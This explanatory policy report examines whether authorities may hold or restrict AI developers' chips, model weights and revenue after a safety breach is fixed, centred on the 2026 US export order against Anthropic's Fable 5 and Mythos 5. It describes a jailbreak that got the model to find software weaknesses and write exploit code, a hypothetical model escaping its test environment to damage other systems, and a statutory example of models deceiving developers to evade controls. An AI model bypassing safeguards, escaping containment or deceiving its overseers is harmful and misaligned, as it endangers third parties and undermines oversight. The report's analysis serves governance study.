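# Keeping or seizing an AI developer's compute, model weights or revenue after a safety breach has been fixed

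## What does it mean to keep an AI developer's assets after a breach is fixed?

Keeping an AI developer's assets after a breach means that a public authority continues to hold the developer's property, or to restrict how the developer uses it, even though the developer has fixed the fault that gave the authority reason to act. The most important assets are the computing hardware that trains and runs AI models, the models themselves, and the money they bring in. Little has been written specifically on this subject. Much of the relevant law comes from criminal procedure and from court cases unrelated to AI, so arguments often have to rely on analogy.

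A *breach* is either a violation of a legal safety duty or a safety incident that gives an authority power to act. Legislators have to decide how serious an incident must be before it has legal consequences, and California's threshold is high. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "critical safety incident" as one that involves death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage), or a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls. A model that wrecked another company's servers but hurt nobody might not qualify. The immediate consequence of a qualifying incident is a duty to report it within 15 days, not seizure of the developer's assets.

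*Remediation* is the developer's repair of the fault that caused the breach. The *formal end* of the breach comes when the authority or a court accepts that the developer is back in compliance. This can be much later than the repair, because it is hard for outsiders to verify that a fault in an AI system is gone.

### Chips, weights and money

*Compute* is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it is the easiest ingredient of AI to control because it is physical. Whoever possesses a chip can shut everyone else out, if necessary by unplugging it from the network or power supply, and a chip running one user's calculation cannot run another's at the same time. An authority that takes a developer's chips therefore deprives the developer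 of all use of them, and it can count how many it has taken.

Most AI development happens on rented chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, so the hardware a developer uses may well belong to a cloud company that broke no rule. Hardware also loses value, which means even a temporary seizure causes some permanent loss. On Sastry and colleagues' 2024 figures, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles roughly every two to two and a half years, so a buyer one year after a seizure would get about a third to two-fifths more computing for the same money. Scarcity slows the loss of value, since old chips hold their price better when new ones are hard to get, and they describe rich companies waiting months or years for large orders. But scarcity also makes a seizure worse for the developer, which cannot simply buy replacements.

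*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and help determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The California statute defines them similarly. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, weights are valuable because they embody the data, algorithms and computing that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without repeating that work. They need only the model's architecture, which they might work out from the weights, and enough compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

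They also consider it extremely difficult to find out which computers are running a given copy. RAND is somewhat more hopeful about detecting the copying, because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage and a transfer that large is easier to notice. That helps a developer guard its weights against thieves, but it helps an authority much less if the worry is that the developer has kept a spare copy, because the developer runs the monitoring. Mistakes also tend to be permanent. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. So an authority does not deprive the developer of anything merely by holding a copy of the weights.

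*Revenue* is simpler in one respect, because dollars are interchangeable. US federal law reflects this in civil forfeiture, in which the government proceeds against the property itself. Under *Civil forfeiture of fungible property* (2019), a section of the US Code, the government does not have to identify the specific cash or bank deposit involved in an offence, and the owner cannot defend against forfeiture by showing that identical money has since replaced it. The section also lists precious metals and financial instruments payable to whoever holds them, but not computer chips or software. The difficulty is working out how much of a developer's income the breach produced, since the developer may sell many services built on several models.

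### Restriction, seizure, retention, forfeiture

Four terms describe what an authority can do with these assets, and ordinary speech tends to run them together.

- A *restriction* is an order that limits what the developer may do with assets it still holds.
- *Seizure* is the taking of an asset out of the developer's possession.
- *Retention* is the continued holding of a seized asset, or the continued enforcement of a restriction, after remediation.
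- *Forfeiture* is the permanent transfer of an asset to the state because of its link to a violation.

The 2026 order on Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, was a restriction. The US Federal Trade Commission also imposed a restriction when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, a measure that *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lists among the consequences of AI incidents. A ban of that kind lets a company keep its property.

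Existing law distinguishes holding property temporarily from taking it permanently. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)245* reproduces the 2022 draft of the EU's rules on recovering criminal assets. The draft defines "freezing" as a temporary ban on moving or disposing of property, or temporary custody of it, and "confiscation" as a final deprivation of property that a court orders in relation to a criminal offence. The final law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1260* (2024), is now in force. US law also separates seizing property from deciding who will own it. Under the general forfeiture rules published on govinfo, the US government's publishing service, an agency that wants to forfeit property without going to court must normally notify interested parties within 60 days of seizing it.

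English police law treats retention as a power in its own right. Section 22 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in *Part II Powers of Entry, Search and Seizure* (2017), allows officers to keep what they have seized "so long as is necessary in all the circumstances", for instance as evidence at a trial or for forensic examination. The wording leaves room for dispute once the original reason for keeping the property has gone. In 2009 a company called Scopelight and its owners sued to get back property that police in Northumbria had lawfully seized, after prosecutors had decided not to bring charges. Sharp (2009), the trial judge, considered the scope of the police's power to retain the property as a preliminary issue, and Leveson dealt with the same issue on appeal. The question was whether the police could keep the property after the decision not to prosecute, so nobody needed to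 show that the seizure had been wrong. A developer that has repaired its model would be making much the same complaint, that the original reason for holding its assets has gone.

### Why the purpose decides

Keeping a developer's assets can only be "necessary" for a particular purpose. An authority can act against a developer to correct the fault, to prevent another, to punish, or to return the gains of the breach or compensate its victims. Its purpose largely determines when it must release the assets.

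Suppose an authority shuts down a cluster of chips because the model running there has a defect. Once the defect is fixed, the shutdown has served its purpose, and continuing it needs another justification. Preventing future breaches takes longer, because the authority is then concerned with the developer as well as the defect, and a company may fix one defect but keep the careless testing that produced it. An authority could reasonably want to see the testing change, or some months pass without trouble, before giving anything back.

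Punishment and repayment are both responses to what has already happened. Fixing the fault may earn the developer some leniency, but it does not reduce the victims' losses or the profits the developer made while the fault existed. An order to give up such profits is called *disgorgement*.

All four purposes appear in practice, but not equally often. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI harms. The system's design was changed in 112 of them (10.57%), with AI companies involved in 109 of those changes. Punitive consequences followed in 114 incidents (10.75%), with regulators or other government bodies involved in 101. Victims received compensation in 65 (6.13%). This suggests that developers make most of the corrections, while governments impose most of the punishments. The figures are rough because the database relies heavily on press reports and a language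 model did most of the sorting, agreeing with human coders on the type of response 87% of the time. The purposes can also overlap. Xiao and colleagues class the Rite Aid ban as punitive, but a ban also stops a company from repeating the harm, and this one came with new oversight requirements. None of their ten categories of response covers assets that an authority keeps after a repair.

In the law of contempt, which deals with people who disobey a court, US judges have tied how long a sanction lasts to its purpose. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell*, Blackmun (1994) explained for the Supreme Court that a court may jail someone until he hands over property it has ordered him to surrender, or fine him for each day he refuses, and the pressure stops when he obeys. A fixed sentence for a finished act of disobedience is punishment, and later obedience does not shorten it. The U.S. Department of Justice's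 *Tests for Distinguishing Between Civil and Criminal Contempt* uses the traditional image of a person under a coercive order holding the "keys to his own cell". It treats compensation as a separate category, which a court may award unconditionally.

In *Bagwell*, a Virginia judge fined a miners' union more than $64 million for violating an order during a strike, and he called the fines coercive. After the union and the mining companies settled, the judge cancelled the roughly $12 million due to the companies but insisted on the remaining $52 million, due to the state and two counties, although there was no longer a strike to influence. The Supreme Court held that these fines were criminal and that the union should have had a jury trial. Blackmun reasoned that a sanction's stated purpose cannot alone determine whether it is criminal, and that the union had no way to clear the fines once the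 judge had imposed them. If the same reasoning applied to AI, an authority that kept a developer's chips and called this corrective, but named nothing the developer could do to get them back, would be punishing the developer and might owe it the safeguards that go with punishment. That is an inference, because the case concerned a court's own orders, not a regulator's.

Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result, added that holding someone until he complies makes sense only if the order demands an identifiable act. No single act can show compliance with a general prohibition on future conduct and so justify release. A developer can comply with an order to install a particular safeguard by installing it, but a developer with a duty not to let its models cause serious harm can repair a particular fault without ever reaching a point at which it has plainly complied.

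Prevention fits the contempt scheme badly because it is forward-looking, like coercion, but repairing the fault is not enough to achieve it. Most disagreement about retention is therefore likely to concern prevention, and specifically the *release criteria*, the conditions that must be met before an authority returns an asset or lifts a restriction. An authority that wants only correction can base these criteria on the fault, but one that wants prevention has to base them on the developer's conduct and specify how much evidence is enough.

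### A hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer's model got out of its test environment and damaged other companies' computer systems. The developer has since found and repaired the fault. An authority lawfully holds 10,000 of the developer's chips, a copy of the model's weights, and the developer's revenue from the months of the breach. Assume that the repair is genuine, even if the authority can't yet be sure of it, and that the developer still has its own copies of the weights.

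The chips are a large installation that needs a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip when they wrote, would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. The authority can leave the machines switched off while they age, or find someone to run them. Once the model's fault has been fixed, it has to be settled whether the authority may still keep the chips and, if it does, who bears their loss in value. If the developer was renting the chips, these questions also affect their owner.

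If the developer repaired the fault by training the model further, its own weights have changed and the authority is holding the faulty version. Returning that copy would give the developer nothing it lacks, but keeping it means protecting it from thieves who could run it. The authority might order *model deletion* (also called algorithmic disgorgement), which destroys the model, or use *weight escrow*, in which a third party keeps the weights and releases them only on set conditions. Either way, it has to decide how useful it is to control one copy when others exist, and whether the repaired model is still the model that caused the damage.

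The revenue is easy to store and will not become obsolete. The developer earned it before the repair, so the authority must decide whether the repair should affect what happens to the money. It must also decide how much of the money came from the breach, whether to count all the income or only the profit, and whether the companies whose systems were damaged have a better claim to it than the state.

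## Has a government restricted an AI developer and then lifted the restriction?

Yes, several governments have. In the case closest to this report's subject, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 because of a reported weakness in the models' safeguards, and withdrew the order 18 days later. Italy, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia had already restricted chatbots and then lifted the restrictions. None of these measures involved seizing a developer's chips, weights or revenue, so they are evidence of how authorities decide that a fault has been repaired, but not of how they would treat a developer's property once they had it.

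### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that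 time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models available.

The order's effect was therefore much wider than its terms, which allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans and to apply for a licence to serve anyone else. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the licence requirement would apply "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

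Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. US export controls normally work through published rules that list the goods, software and technology for which an exporter needs a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also write to a single company, telling it that it needs one. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement then binds the company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule involves. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The order could cover Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country.

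Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Dawn's report on the letter, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick gave that risk as his reason for acting.

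Both grounds are open to doubt. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. Using a model over the internet may also not be an export at all, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally is not an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Rozenshtein nonetheless thought the legal framework plausible on its face. He thought export law could reach the weights most easily, but a control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly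 any of its customers.

### How serious was the fault?

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards (a *jailbreak*) and used it to get the model to point out weaknesses in software.

Rozenshtein presents both Anthropic's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities. Another, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the controls "a last resort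 after begging them for hours to work with us".

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had revealed a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if this were enough to recall a product, no leading developer could release anything.

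Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledges that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how a weakness could be exploited. But Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the technique had not unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart.

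Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. However, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point about other models in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington (Spencer Fane counts more than 80 signatories). The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can do little to test its side of the argument. On the available evidence, Anthropic's description of this jailbreak looks better supported than the government's.

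That doesn't refute the government's case, because much of its complaint was about how Anthropic behaved when officials raised the problem. If officials doubted that the company would act on a more serious warning, their purpose was prevention, and fixing the jailbreak could not have satisfied them without promises about future conduct, which they eventually got.

Some people suspected a less respectable motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, after a dispute about military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports. The ruling concerned a different department and measure, so it does not establish why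 Commerce acted, but it makes it easier to see why an order without published criteria attracted suspicion.

### How the restriction came off

Four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking for the specific criteria and timetable for rescinding the licence requirement, and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the government had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the fault before issuing the order. Meanwhile, according to people cited by Fortune (2026), officials were privately telling Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns; only the government could decide when Anthropic had done so.

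The technical fix was a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation with the main model and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic trained it on the behaviour in Amazon's report and said that it stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and those requests then went to an older model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

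That verdict is hard to weigh because CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic's summary of its opinion does not separate them. If CAISI also thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its opinion is weak evidence that the repair made the difference. Anthropic also maintains that no developer can make a model fully proof against jailbreaks. If so, the government could not sensibly have waited until Fable 5 had no jailbreaks before lifting the restriction.

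The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 remained offline.

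So the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models, because it could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI complied without an order. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

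Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Anthropic promised, and what the letter left out

In the letter of 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models", according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He based the decision on a new assessment of the risk of diversion and on three undertakings by the company:

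- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

(Bloomberg's reporters Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, quote the first undertaking as "deter", not "detect".)

Anthropic published its own, fuller list of commitments the same day. It promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It said it would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, report them, and share the new safeguards it built in response. It also promised to set up joint research teams, provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing, and work towards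 a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. The compute allocation was the closest the case came to the state gaining use of a developer's hardware, but Anthropic offered the allocation itself and kept the machines.

Nearly all of this concerns Anthropic's future conduct. None of the three undertakings in the letter mentions the jailbreak that started the dispute, and neither list has an end date. The government lifted the order and got continuing cooperation in return, without having to keep anything of Anthropic's. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms of the undertakings are undisclosed, so it is unclear how demanding the bargain is.

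The sentence that Baran quotes from the letter removes the licence requirement for both models, although the Atlantic Council describes the letter as confining Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. In practice, Mythos 5 stayed confined. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had restored the model for the US organisations approved four days earlier and was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners at home and abroad. The limit seems to have continued by agreement after the legal order ended. Some of it was Anthropic's own choice, since it had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. An informal limit like this could be harder to challenge than a formal one, because a customer who wants access has no order to contest.

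According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the letter contained no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm was not neutral, since it had represented a customer that sued over the order, but the text it quotes supports its criticism. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He could therefore reimpose the controls over events Anthropic could not prevent, even if it kept its commitments, and the letter did not define which changes would count.

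No court ruled on any of this. Legion, a litigation-technology company with staff in Canada, was the customer that sued in Washington on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Legion dropped the case once it had its access back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic never sued over the export order, and the law firm HSF Kramer suggests that companies may get faster and better results by cooperating than by litigating. That may well be right for a company losing customers every day, but when a restriction ends before a judge can examine it, the government remains free to make the same legal claim again.

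### The government's defence and the proposed reforms

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before Congress in July. He said that it rested on national security concerns and was a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models across the government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and said that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The four House members had asked about such a review because the section on emerging technologies provides for interagency consultation and public notice.

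There is a reasonable case for letting the government act this quickly, because months of public consultation would be useless if a jailbreak really did give foreign intelligence services a powerful hacking tool. Anthropic agreed in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The disagreement is mostly about what the government must show to impose a restriction and how a company can get it lifted.

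The Atlantic Council made the most detailed proposals. It wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use, and Congress to then write them into law. The criteria would state which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice the developer gets and how it can appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would assess the model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could act only on CAISI's written finding. Before ordering a company to suspend public access, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

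A 30-day expiry date would not have shortened the Fable 5 order, which lasted 18 days. The requirement for a written finding would have mattered more, because the government would have had to state how much harm it thought the jailbreak could do. But the expiry rule would matter a great deal in a longer dispute. Without an end date, the developer has to persuade the authority that it has repaired the fault, whereas the rule requires the authority to find fresh grounds for continuing the order past 30 days. After a genuine repair, it might have none.

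Others proposed narrower changes. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in an existing temporary category of its export list, once it had identified the technical features that concerned it, so that every developer would know the threshold. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A scale written by developers would need independent scoring before a government could rely on it.

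The Congressional Research Service set out three options for Congress in a report of 31 July, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*: more oversight, new legislation, or waiting for the courts to resolve the government's disputes with Anthropic. Now that Legion's case is over, waiting for the courts would do little about the export order.

In November 2026 BIS extended its use of company-specific letters through a rule on foreign access to advanced chips in data centres. The rule gives BIS a new power to tell individual companies that they need a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The power covers chips, not models, but BIS again claimed authority over remote access, although Congress still had not passed the bill to grant it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)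 notes that the same rule formally removed a Biden-era export control on model weights. The administration had already said it would not enforce that control. Published US export rules therefore contain less about AI models than they did before the Fable 5 order, and they do not state the conditions under which a developer might receive a similar letter.

### Restrictions in other countries

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. In April the Garante set out its conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, establish a valid legal basis for using it, let people object to that use or have errors dealt with, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI still had to run a public information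 campaign and introduce proper age checks, and the Garante continued an investigation that later led to a fine.

South Korea's privacy regulator recommended that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, suspend new downloads of its app until its handling of data complied with Korean law. DeepSeek agreed and suspended them from 15 February 2025, but people who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed on 28 April. By then the regulator had found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and it told the company to delete the prompts it had passed to a Chinese firm.

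Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X, the social network that hosts Grok, added safeguards, which Malaysia said it would keep monitoring. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, based on written commitments from X, and said it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

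In each case the authority kept some control over the company after lifting the main restriction, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. Italy differed by publishing a list of specific steps with deadlines, so OpenAI and the public could see what ChatGPT's return required. This was easier for the Garante than it would have been for Commerce, because it is simple to check whether a website has a privacy notice, but someone can always find another jailbreak. Commerce could still have told Anthropic which tests Fable 5 had to pass and who would run them.

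## What do AI laws and bills say about when a measure ends?

AI laws and bills say very little about when a measure ends. None of the provisions in the table below expressly lets an authority keep a developer's assets after the developer has repaired the fault, but few require the authority to return anything. The clearest rule on ending a measure was in EU product law. It required authorities to lift a restriction promptly once a company had taken effective action, but the EU deleted it before the EU had an AI law.

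Most of the enacted law on this question is European. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 93*), gives the Commission power over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates these models and fines their developers. Amendments to the Act of July 2026, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extend the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The deleted product rule was in *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008).

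The American texts are mostly bills. Representative Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives, would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident. Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), in the US Senate, would make developers submit their systems for government testing. The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would go much further and have the most dangerous systems destroyed. A draft treaty on AI chips is also published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

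| Instrument | Trigger | What it reaches | Who decides | What ends the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (law) | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Availability of a general-purpose model | European Commission | No rule; binding commitments can avert a measure |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5 (law) | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | Availability of a general-purpose model | European Commission | No rule |
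| EU AI Act, Articles 75a to 75c (law) | Non-compliance, suspected or established | Products that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office | Binding commitments can close the case |
| Regulation 765/2008, Article 21 (deleted in the EU, kept in the UK) | A measure against a product under product law | Availability of the product | National authorities | The company shows that it has taken effective action |
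| California's SB 53 (law) | A critical safety incident | No asset; the developer must report within 15 days | No decision needed | Nothing to end |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A "covered incident" has occurred | Operation of the model and access to it; preservation of its weights | Secretary of homeland security | No rule |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Failure to take part in testing or hand over materials | Deployment; weights on request | Secretary of energy runs the programme | The deployment ban ends on compliance; no rule on returning weights |
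| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill, from its sponsors' summary) | Work on superintelligence; advanced AI development generally | Models and companies | A new federal agency | The general pause ends when the agency has working rules |
| Draft treaty, notes to Article VI (proposal) | None; monitoring applies without a violation | Production and sale of AI chips | Treaty members and a monitoring agency | No rule in the notes |

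### The EU's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to meet its legal duties. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A third option is to ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the harshest request but has the least specific trigger, the general phrase "where necessary and appropriate". Under Article 101, the Commission can fine developers that do not comply with these requests.

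Under the article, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". This procedure helps a developer avoid a restriction, but the article contains no equivalent for a developer that is already under one and has since repaired its model.

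The Commission could presumably withdraw its own request, or hold another dialogue and accept commitments, but Article 93 doesn't require it to do either. Even in the first dialogue, it "may" accept adequate commitments but doesn't have to. The article also sets no end date for commitments, so a developer could settle a dispute about one fault by taking on duties that continue after the fault is fixed. Anthropic did something similar to get the export-control order on Fable 5 lifted, although the EU would record the bargain in a formal decision.

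Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, without waiting for a dialogue and before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and if it makes a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that there appears to be one at first sight.

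The regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures and doesn't require the Commission to renew them, although it sets time limits elsewhere. For example, a developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years to collect a fine. Interim measures are by nature temporary, but the regulation doesn't specify what event ends them.

It does require the Commission to close fining proceedings by a decision if the Commission finds no grounds for a fine. But this rule mentions neither interim measures nor restrictions under Article 93, so a developer could escape a fine and still have to argue that the restriction should be lifted. A court might well accept that argument, particularly if the Commission had found no infringement, but the developer would be relying on the court's view of proportionality rather than on a specific clause.

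The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, the requested measures prove ineffective, the original decision rested on misleading information, or the systemic risks change significantly. The list is not exhaustive. The last ground doesn't require misconduct, so a developer that kept every commitment could face a new case because misuse of its model had become more dangerous. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved a similar freedom in the Fable 5 case, but referred more vaguely to changed circumstances.

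None of this puts an asset in the Commission's possession, and the regulation gives it no power to remove hardware. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

### The release rule the EU deleted

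Article 21(4) of Regulation 765/2008 required an authority that had restricted, withdrawn or recalled a product to see that the measure was "promptly withdrawn or amended" when the company demonstrated that it had taken effective action. The company had to prove this. Once it did, the authority could not leave the measure unchanged, but it could replace a ban with something milder, such as a warning.

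*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), on EUR-Lex, removed the whole chapter containing this rule and has applied in full since July 2021. A table at the end matches old provisions with their replacements. The first three paragraphs of Article 21, on reasons, remedies and hearings, became Article 18, but the fourth paragraph has no replacement.

Parts of the new regulation still suggest that a measure should end when the problem does. National authorities can prohibit a product if the company has failed to correct it or if the non-compliance or risk "persists". They must have procedures for verifying that a company has taken corrective action, and they must tell the Commission when they withdraw certain measures against seriously dangerous products. They must also use all their powers proportionately. A company that had repaired its product could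 reasonably argue that the non-compliance no longer persisted and that the authority had lost its ground for acting, though it would not have needed this argument under the old rule.

Developers of general-purpose models are in an even weaker position. Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, gives them only the protections in Article 18 of the product regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must normally hear the developer first and give it at least 10 working days to respond. The old release rule does not cover general-purpose models, because the EU had already deleted it and because Article 94 applies only Article 18.

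If an authority acts urgently without a hearing, Article 18 requires it to hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly. A developer that had fixed the fault by then could say so, but Article 18 provides no second review for a developer that needed six months to fix it.

Other laws still contain the idea behind the old rule. The UK kept it after leaving the EU, in *Article 21 Restrictive measures*, for the products that its surveillance law covers. The EU's law on medical devices has a stricter version, according to the copy in Coda's *Article 99 good administrative practice*. An authority must withdraw or amend its measure "immediately" once the company shows both that its corrective action was effective and that the device complies with the regulation.

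The difference between the two tests would matter for AI. Anthropic's new classifier looks like effective action against the jailbreak that caused the Fable 5 dispute, so it might have been enough under the 2008 wording. The medical-device wording would also have required Anthropic to show that the model met every applicable requirement, which is a much larger task if one requirement is to keep the risk of misuse low. Still, a company whose AI software counts as a medical device has a clearer right to release in the EU than the developer of a leading general-purpose model.

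### Products built on the developer's own model

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI *system*, such as a chatbot or coding assistant that runs on a model. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, including the leading developers' main consumer products. There are exceptions for uses such as policing and regulated machinery.

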